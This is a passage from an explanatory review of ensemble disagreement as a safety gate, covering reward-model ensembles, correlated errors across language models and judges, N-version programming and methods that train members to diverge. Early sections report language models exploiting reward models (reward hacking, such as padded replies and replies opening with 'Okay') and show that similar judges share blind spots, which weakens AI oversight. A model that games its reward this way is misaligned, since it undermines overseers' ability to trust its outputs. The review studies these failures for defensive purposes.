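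This suggests treating very large disagreement as good evidence of a bad answer, rather than subtracting disagreement from every reward. On ordinary answers, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality (−0.05), so penalising small differences in disagreement would mostly add noise. On answers from their search, the correlation was −0.70.

The search worked because it gave the second model's low score about ten times as much weight as the first model's high score, not because of raw disagreement. With equal weights, the success rate in the simulated setting fell from 93% to 16%. The second reward model was in effect being used to measure quality, so the method depends on that model being right. As the researchers acknowledge, the method can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly, such as the padded answer.

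Other work supports training reward models on difficult examples. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that language models trained with these reward models moved less from their starting point, but a separate language model rated their answers higher. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that holding a model closer to its starting version while it learns from recorded data can increase reward hacking when it later trains on live scores.

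It's less clear that retraining can ever remove enough errors. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much more recent language model, to reply as a mental-health counsellor. With a single reward model, the reward score rose steadily, but the score on an outside benchmark of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

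The researchers collected the habits the language model had used to exploit the reward model and built about 15,000 new training pairs in which the preferred reply had none of them. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model. The language model exploited the new reward model too, mostly in new ways. The two reward models were 78.5% and 78.6% accurate on ordinary test pairs, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

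Correcting the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 of the latest replies and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. It could then add a written rule against one of them, and a smaller model checked every reply against the current rules. A reply lost half a point for each violation. The benchmark score stayed at about 3.84 late in training, even though the reward model's score was lower than before.

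This method gets its extra information from a model that reads many replies together, not from disagreement. That model can detect a habit that looks harmless in any single reply, so the method could catch padding that every member of an ensemble rewards. It could do so only once the padding is common enough to show up in a sample of 32 replies, and only if the model that writes the rules identifies padding as a fault.

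## Do separately built models make separate mistakes?

The members of a typical deep ensemble share their data and design, and so share any bias that comes from them. One remedy is to compare models that different teams built separately. Engineers were already doing this with ordinary software in the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs ran the control system for the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results.

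A safety gate that relies on disagreement between programs works only if the programs rarely make the same mistake at the same time. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each of the 27 programs first passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs on each test with those of a trusted program.

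The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once on two of those tests. Programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of those too.

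About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, some programmers tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

They tested only one small problem and didn't conclude that redundant programs are useless. Their count also somewhat overstates the danger for a gate based on disagreement, because two programs that fail the same test can give different wrong outputs, and comparing the outputs would catch that.

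Independence is also very hard to show when failures are rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs, so checking this would take hundreds of millions of runs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that needs extreme reliability.

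In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Majority voting still reduced failures substantially, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

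Voting helped less in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. Taking the majority of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

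### How often two models accept the same false claim

The effect of shared errors on a gate is easy to calculate for two models that judge whether claims are true. Suppose they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to calculate how many of the better model's errors the other model exposes by disagreeing. The table shows this calculation for two models with error rates of 10% and 5%.

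| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' errors makes joint errors five times as common as they would be if the errors were independent, and leaves about half of the better model's errors undetected. The correlation can't exceed 0.69 here because the better model makes only half as many errors as the other.

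Pairing a model with a less similar one doesn't necessarily reduce shared mistakes, because accuracy matters too. If a model with a 20% error rate replaced the one with 10%, and the correlation fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the share of false claims that both models accept would rise from 2.5% to 2.7%.

### More capable models make more similar errors

Language models make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

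Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture and size.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models using a different measure. Two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are independent, so they measured how much more often two models agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. They also used the probability each model gave to every option, not just its final choice. Among models from different developers, similarity rose with capability. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

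Some of this overlap may be harmless. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts. Answer keys also contain mistakes. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent errors could be right answers that the key marks as wrong, and good models would agree on those. The studies are therefore better evidence that errors overlap than of how quickly the overlap is growing.

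The overlap also affects models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges generally overrated less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as right if the judge had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues asked judges to mark written answers without a key. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge from another company can therefore still be biased towards the model it checks.

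### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The same arithmetic limits an ensemble of reward models with a shared bias.

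The results were similar on two other sets of 1,000 items.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94% on the main test. The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified the best judge from the same items, and a user wouldn't know in advance which judge was best.

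In the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The counts imply that the judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. A gate that accepted only unanimous answers would have accepted 319, 29 of them wrong. It would have caught the panel's other 251 errors, but only by sending the remaining 681 items to a person.

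Unanimity was informative, since 90.9% of unanimous answers were right, compared with 72.0% of all majority answers. But if the nine votes had been independent, a unanimous answer would have been almost certain to be right. Some of the "errors" are debatable because the annotators were often divided. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the items by how much the annotators disagreed, but that explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Ambiguity may explain more than that, because grouping the items this way doesn't measure whether an ambiguous item pulls every judge towards the same label.

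### Why pairwise correlation isn't enough

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more models.

| Number of questions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Any given pair is wrong together | 10 | 10 |
| All three are wrong | 10 | 0 |
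| The models disagree | 30 | 30 |
| The majority is wrong | 10 | 30 |
| The majority is wrong and the models disagree | 0 | 30 |

Suppose two groups of three models have identical individual error rates and pairwise correlations, and disagreement raises the same number of alarms in each. In group A, all three models are wrong together on ten questions, and exactly one model is wrong on each of thirty others. Every alarm is false, and disagreement misses all ten of the majority's errors. In group B, exactly two models are wrong on each of thirty questions, so every alarm is justified and disagreement misses none of the majority's errors. The pairwise figures can't show that group A is much better for voting and group B is much better for an alarm.

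Chen measured how often every model failed in groups of up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Models | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| Science, written answers | not stated | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The counts are small, so the rates are uncertain: the 95% confidence interval for programming runs from 2.6% to 17.6%. In mathematics, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.1% of questions, less than half the observed rate. Chen attributes this gap to questions that every model gets wrong. If 5% of questions were like this and each model failed independently on 15% of the rest, the pairwise correlation would be only 0.22, but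 adding models could never reduce the joint failure rate below 5%.

The science results depend heavily on the format of the question. The written version used questions from the same collection with the options removed. Every model can fail a written question, but when there are a few options, at least one of many models is likely to pick the right answer, even by guessing.

However, a failure shared by every model can still be detected. If sixty-seven models all fail a mathematics problem, they may give many different wrong answers, and a gate would then register plenty of disagreement. A router that picks one model's answer can't get such a problem right, but a gate that can defer to a person may catch it easily.

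### Different families and internal signals

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. The pairs were drawn from 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets and covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews.

The researchers also tested whether looking inside the models would help. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so their probes might disagree. The table compares probes with the models' own yes/no answers, after the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same number of claims.

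| Share of false claims | Yes/no answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Probes shared fewer errors than the yes/no answers did, almost entirely because each probe was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for the yes/no answers). The comparison somewhat favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims, while the yes/no answers were produced without such training. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

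Pairing models from different families barely helped. With one kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This was partly because two of the five families contributed a single, less accurate model each, which could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without those two models, the correlation was still lower across families than within them, but shared acceptance fell by at most about one percentage point.

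Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. So "use a model from another company" is a poor rule for choosing a checker. It would be better to measure each candidate pair's accuracy and shared errors on claims like those the system will face.

These results come from models that had to judge claims from fixed datasets without reasoning first. Models that reason at length or check each other's work might share more errors or fewer.

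### Shared errors that contradictions reveal

Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without labels by pairing claims so that exactly one in each pair is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on their rate of shared error.

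Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, and these contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim. If both do, their answers are consistent, just as they would be if both had accepted only the true claim.

No calculation on the same answers can raise this bound without further assumptions. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", we can't tell from their answers alone whether they are both right or both wrong. For the same reason, the scores of reward models can't reveal a bias that all the models share.

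On the three harder datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' yes/no answers jointly accepted were false. The contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. These figures correct for a tendency to answer "yes" too often, which makes contradictions more common and the lower bound look stronger.

The lower bound shrinks as models become more consistent. It would be zero for two models that never contradict themselves, however many false beliefs they share. A low bound therefore doesn't show that a pair of models is safe to rely on, though the method is useful for proving that a pair is unsafe. The method also depends on using pairs of statements that can't both be true. "The patient has asthma" and "the patient has diabetes" can both be true, so two models that accept both may have made no mistake.

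The bound also doesn't identify the shared errors that are consistent, but ordinary confidence can find some of the errors that disagreement misses. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that both probes had accepted by confidence, measured as how close either probe was to rejecting them. This ranking detected shared errors with an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the kind of probe. When reviewers checked the least confident tenth of the accepted claims, about 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random sample. A classifier trained to find shared errors reached an AUROC of up to 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones.

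### Errors that only another model exposes

The strongest evidence in favour of separately built models comes from comparing them with repeated answers from a single model. A common way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers have the same meaning. This method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

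Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, added answers from other models. Their score has two parts:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

cross-model disagreement = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity between its answers and those of other models.

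Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated meanings to 1 for identical ones. A model's self-disagreement and the cross-model part always add up to one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Suppose a model answers "1912" ten times, and its answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to those of other models. Its self-disagreement is 0, so the cross-model part is 0.7. A system that only repeated the question to this model would treat the answer as certain.

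The tests covered five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks including factual questions, translation and summaries. Both methods used ten answers per question. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, the wrong ones had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than the right ones. The combined score improved average AUROC on every task, by as much as 0.15 on questions that require facts from several documents. It also helped with larger commercial models. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although 0.58 is still a weak signal.

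Cross-model disagreement was often a poor score by itself. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for three tasks.

| Task | Self-disagreement | Cross-model disagreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| Questions needing several documents | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.609 |

For trivia questions and summaries, disagreement was worse than repeated sampling alone, but adding it to repeated sampling improved the ranking. This matches the results on images, where disagreement did badly as a replacement for total uncertainty. On text, disagreement worked best when a question had one right answer, because models that answered correctly agreed and the others gave different wrong answers. A news story has many good summaries, so models can disagree without any of them being wrong.

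The test may miss some shared errors because a larger Llama model graded the answers, and any mistake it shared with the five models would count as correct. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models with similar training data may agree when they shouldn't.

Their result is compatible with the large overlap other studies found, partly because the tasks differ in how many wrong answers are possible. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong verdict, so two models that are both wrong always agree. A question such as "In which year did the bridge open?" has many wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong will often give different answers. On the two leaderboards, models that were both wrong agreed less often when there were more wrong options, which fits this pattern, though the leaderboards also tested different models.

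This suggests asking a second model to answer the question itself and comparing the two answers, instead of asking it to approve the first model's answer. Models that don't know the answer would have more chances to disagree if each wrote its own. Comparing written answers wouldn't expose a misconception that both models had learned, such as a wrong date repeated across the web. Chen's science questions would be a good test of this because models answered them both with and without options, but the study counted how often all the models were wrong, not how often they gave the same wrong answer.

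## Can members be trained to disagree where they lack knowledge?

Separately built models often share mistakes, and few teams can afford to build several. A cheaper approach is to use one dataset and one design but train the members to differ in more than their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much members that differ only in their seeds already disagree where they lack knowledge.

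### Digits on misleading backgrounds

In a TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) tested ordinary seed diversity against a misleading cue. Each training image was a black handwritten digit on a small photograph, and each digit had its own set of backgrounds. A network could therefore classify every training image correctly from the background alone. For the main test, Hidayat reassigned the same backgrounds to different digits, so that the background pointed to a wrong answer. A second test used backgrounds absent from training.

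| Test | Backgrounds per digit | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigned backgrounds | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Reassigned backgrounds | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| New backgrounds | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% |

The largest gain in the main test was 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8), with eight backgrounds per digit. The share of answers that matched the background's digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. Each member trained exactly as a single network would, so the improvement must come from averaging out mistakes the members didn't share.

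With the fewest backgrounds, almost every answer followed the background, and extra members hardly helped. Hidayat measured accuracy, not disagreement. But networks that all follow the background must agree on nearly all their wrong answers, so a gate based on disagreement would miss those errors. With 32 or more backgrounds, the misleading rule was hard to memorise, and a single network was already right more than 91% of the time.

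The gain also depended on the training loss. Hidayat's main networks minimised squared error. With eight backgrounds and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the reported gaps imply that one network was right about 38% of the time and eight networks about 37%. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at sixteen backgrounds. Larger networks relied on the background even more. Two bigger designs, tested singly with eight backgrounds, were right only 13% and 27% of the time.

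Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. That advice doesn't suit a cue this easy to learn, because more seeds produce more networks that follow the cue. A few labelled images with swapped backgrounds would contradict it.

### Adding a fixed random function

The oldest of the main proposals gives each member a source of disagreement that training can't remove. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pair each member with a second network whose random weights never change. The member's prediction is

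trained network + β × fixed random network,

where β sets the size of the random part. Training adjusts only the first network, usually on a noisy or resampled copy of the data, until the sum fits. Where there are data, the trained network learns to cancel the random one. Elsewhere, nothing forces it to.

Suppose an agent has seen only rewards of 0. Ordinary ensemble members may all learn to predict 0 everywhere, and so agree even about states the agent has never visited. Adding a fixed random function to each member's trainable network can make the members disagree about those states. Suppose two members' random functions return 0.7 and −0.4 at a visited state, and 1.2 and −0.9 at an unvisited one. Training teaches their networks to return −0.7 and 0.4 at the visited state, so both members predict 0 there. If the networks return the same values at the unvisited state, the members predict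 0.5 and −0.5.

Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure draws samples from the exact Bayesian posterior. They also tested it with deep networks on exploration tasks. In one, an agent had to find the only rewarding sequence among 2ᴺ sequences of N moves. Of the ensembles they compared, only the one with random functions could solve long versions. In another, the agent had to swing a pole upright, and the ensemble with random functions was the only method that earned any positive reward.

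These agents used the members' differences to find unfamiliar states to visit, whereas a safety gate uses disagreement to avoid mistakes. The experiments show that random functions make members disagree where there are no data, but not that this disagreement ranks errors well. The size of the disagreement also depends on the chosen β, much as a plain ensemble's disagreement can depend on the scale of its starting weights. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which uses 100 small networks of this kind to choose which data to label, treats β as a prior belief about how much uncertainty there is.

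In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate plain deep ensembles "high" for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They rate anchored ensembles, a relative of the random-function method, "medium to high". Anchored ensembles pull each member's weights towards its own random values instead of adding a function. Osband and colleagues found this pull much less effective for exploration, so the rating doesn't directly apply to random functions. Still, it suggests that deliberately added randomness doesn't reliably improve on different seeds.

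### Pushing members apart

Members can also repel each other during training. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, measure how similar two members are by

exp(−distance²/h),

where h sets how far the repulsion reaches. Each training step improves a member's fit and also moves it away from the others. If the distance is between weights, two members can be far apart and still compute the same function, so a second version measures the distance between their predictions on a batch of training inputs. With the right strength of repulsion, the members approach samples from the Bayesian posterior as their number grows without limit. Real ensembles have few members, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the strength can be tuned in practice.

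D'Angelo and Fortuin trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether the ensembles could tell house numbers from familiar images. The table gives one version of each kind of repulsion.

| Ensemble | Accuracy | AUROC of disagreement | AUROC of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.6% | 0.736 | 0.843 |
| Repulsion between weights | 85.9% | 0.735 | 0.838 |
| Repulsion between predictions | 84.9% | 0.758 | 0.791 |

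Repulsion between predictions made disagreement a better signal but made entropy a worse one, and the plain ensemble's entropy still scored best. A developer who looked only at disagreement would have chosen the worse gate. On the easier task of telling digits from clothing, the same repulsion improved the disagreement score from 0.975 to 0.980 and the entropy score from 0.958 to 0.971.

A likely problem with this method is that it pushes predictions apart on training inputs, where the members should agree. Later versions push them apart on other inputs instead. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses unlabelled samples from a different distribution, and *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses points near the edge of the training data.

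Repulsion is more clearly useful in ensembles that need little compute, whose members would otherwise be nearly identical, but it doesn't make them as good as separate networks. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and Spadon (2026) studied ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their small output layers, or heads. Forcing the heads' weights to be nearly perpendicular left their predictions almost the same, with a variance of 0.00005. Penalising correlations between the heads' internal activity instead raised the variance to 0.0093, compared with 0.0221 for a deep ensemble. The penalty also reduced calibration error from 13.5 to 9.0 points, but the deep ensemble's was 3.5. On two stronger networks, the penalty improved AUROC for house numbers from 0.892 to 0.912 and from 0.922 to 0.946 without reducing accuracy.

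### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Neither random functions nor repulsion identifies which differences between members matter. Two methods from 2022 do this using unlabelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background fit these photographs equally well, but they classify a cow on sand differently, so an unlabelled photograph of one can separate the two rules.

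Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first network normally. They then train a second one to fit the same labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. For a yes/no question, the penalty is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities of "yes". If both networks say 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second says 0.1, it is 0.20.

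Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several heads on one network to give statistically independent, rather than opposite, answers on the unlabelled inputs. They point out that a head can contradict another everywhere and still use the same feature. After training, they label a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that is most accurate on them.

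They tested this on bird photographs, using training images in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, their method was right 82.4% of the time. A plain two-member ensemble with the same selection step was right 36.0% of the time, because neither member had learned to ignore the background. Training with different seeds did not fix this kind of shared error in Hidayat's experiment.

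However, the methods need suitable unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the misleading cue gave the right answer in the unlabelled images. Pagliardini and colleagues' method worked best when the cue was always wrong, because it rewards disagreement on every image. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the cue was right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the data departed from these conditions. Using the second-best network design or pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two members brought no meaningful improvement. An engineer who doesn't know what the misleading cue is can't easily check whether the unlabelled data suit either method.

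Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way this training can fail. If the unlabelled inputs are easy to tell from the training data, the second network can identify them and give the opposite answer without learning any new feature. The networks then disagree on that particular collection of inputs, but may not disagree on other unfamiliar ones.

### Members that expect different shifts

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) presents CreDRO, a newer method that needs no unlabelled data. It trains each member for a different amount of expected change in the data. CreDRO assumes that examples that are hard for a network may belong to groups that are rare in the training data but could be common later.

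At each step, a member computes its loss on a batch of examples and learns only from those with the highest losses. With five members and batches of 128, the first learns from the hardest 64 examples, the next three from the hardest 80, 96 and 112, and the last from all 128. The last member therefore trains like an ordinary network, while the first is trained for a future in which hard cases are much more common.

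CreDRO also replaces the usual disagreement score. For each possible answer, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. All the probability distributions within these limits form a credal set, and the score is

highest entropy in the set − lowest entropy in the set.

If the members' probabilities of "yes" range from 0.6 to 0.9, the entropies at those two ends are 0.97 and 0.47 bits, so the score is the difference, 0.50 bits. If every member assigns "yes" a probability of 0.99, the score is 0, as is ordinary disagreement.

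Wang and colleagues trained 20-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each score separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The plain ensemble's score was mutual information.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, plain deep ensemble | AUROC, CreDRO |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.948 | 0.974 |
| Scenes | 0.900 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Clothing | 0.929 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet | 0.889 | 0.911 |

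The new training accounts for only part of this gain. On CIFAR-100, applying a credal score to a plain ensemble raised AUROC from 0.906 to 0.916. The new training with the old score also gave 0.916, and the new training with the credal score gave 0.925. A team that already has a deep ensemble could get about half of the improvement on this test by changing the score, without retraining.

The result on tissue slides is more relevant to a gate. Wang and colleagues trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from two others that used different scanners. They rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Averaged over all rejection rates, CreDRO was more accurate than a plain ensemble, and the advantage remained after they adjusted for each model's accuracy without rejection. An earlier credal method became less accurate on the remaining images as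 it rejected more, so a credal set doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of images by uncertainty.

Mislabelled examples also have high losses, so they might mislead members trained to focus on hard cases. With 20% of the training labels wrong, the AUROC of a five-member CreDRO ensemble on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.914 to 0.836. The ensemble still did better than a version that emphasised examples at random.

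CreDRO can only prepare for changes that have some examples in the training data. Members that focus on hard cases will keep learning from waterbirds on land even if only one waterbird in a hundred appears there. Without any such examples, every training image fits the misleading rule of identifying the bird by its background, so selecting hard images would not teach a member to ignore the background.

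### Distance from the training data

A different kind of score measures how far an input is from the training data. It is usually the distance between the input's features, meaning the numbers in one of the network's last layers, and the features of the training examples. This score can be high even when every member confidently gives the same answer, where disagreement fails.

Distance has a weakness of its own. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may discard everything irrelevant to that choice and give a house number almost the same features as a cat. This is called feature collapse. Some methods try to prevent it by training the features φ so that

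L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′, with fixed positive constants L₁ and L₂. Inputs that differ then keep different features.

Gillis and Spadon show that the quality of the features matters a great deal. They tested a method closely related to a distance score. It learns combinations of features that are near zero on the training data and flags inputs for which they aren't. On a network with 82% accuracy, the method's AUROC for house numbers was 0.22, so it usually rated them as more typical than real test images. Disagreement among perpendicular heads on the same features reached 0.69. On a network with 94% accuracy, the method reached 0.79 and disagreement reached 0.87. For unfamiliar categories of similar photographs, the method was no better than guessing on either network. A version that used the direction of the output and ignored its size raised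 the AUROC by 0.16 to 0.18.

Even a perfect measure of distance wouldn't measure error. Osband and colleagues argue that, in exploration, how rarely an agent has visited a state needn't match how uncertain it is about the best action there, because the measure of rarity isn't learned from the task. Zenk and colleagues found that distance was usually best at spotting unfamiliar medical scans but not at finding bad outlines.

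In theory, an ensemble's disagreement can be equivalent to a measure of novelty. In random network distillation, one network learns to imitate a fixed random network on the training inputs, and its error on a new input serves as a novelty score. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, the squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. The imitation never uses the labels, so in this limit, mislabelling the entire training set wouldn't change the ensemble's variance. Finite networks can behave differently, but the result is a reason to expect disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs better than it detects wrong answers.

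### False alarms and lost accuracy

The measured losses in accuracy from forcing members to disagree are small. Repulsion between predictions lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and the disagreement penalty of Pagliardini and colleagues lowered ensemble accuracy from 92% to 91.2% in their test on unfamiliar photographs. CreDRO instead raised accuracy from 95.7% to 96.4% and slightly improved calibration.

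False alarms are a more serious objection. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and engineers train the members to disagree on its unlabelled scans. The members might then disagree on all of the next 1,000 scans, even if the ensemble would be right on 900 of them. The gate would separate the new scans from the old ones perfectly, but radiologists would still have to read all 1,000 to find the 100 errors. Most experiments on these methods test whether a score identifies unfamiliar inputs, so they can't rule out this problem.

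Some studies don't test whether disagreement detects failures. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) compared four ways to train a five-member ensemble and chose random resampling of the patients over penalties for agreement. It based the choice on how much of the uncertainty came from disagreement and how different the members' internal representations were. More disagreement isn't necessarily better, since adding noise to each member would also increase it. *Lost in the Folds* did test failure detection, and it recommends members that differ only in their random seeds when the ensemble is used to decide which scans to refer.

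Ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds therefore remain a sensible default for a general-purpose gate. The best recent evidence for replacing them is for CreDRO, though it comes mostly from small photographs. Training on unlabelled data is worth trying when engineers suspect a particular misleading cue and can collect examples where that cue doesn't go with the correct answer. They can then label a few of the deferred cases to find out which member to keep. Lee and colleagues found that 16 labels were enough to choose between two heads.

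### Information that no member has

The methods suit different failures.

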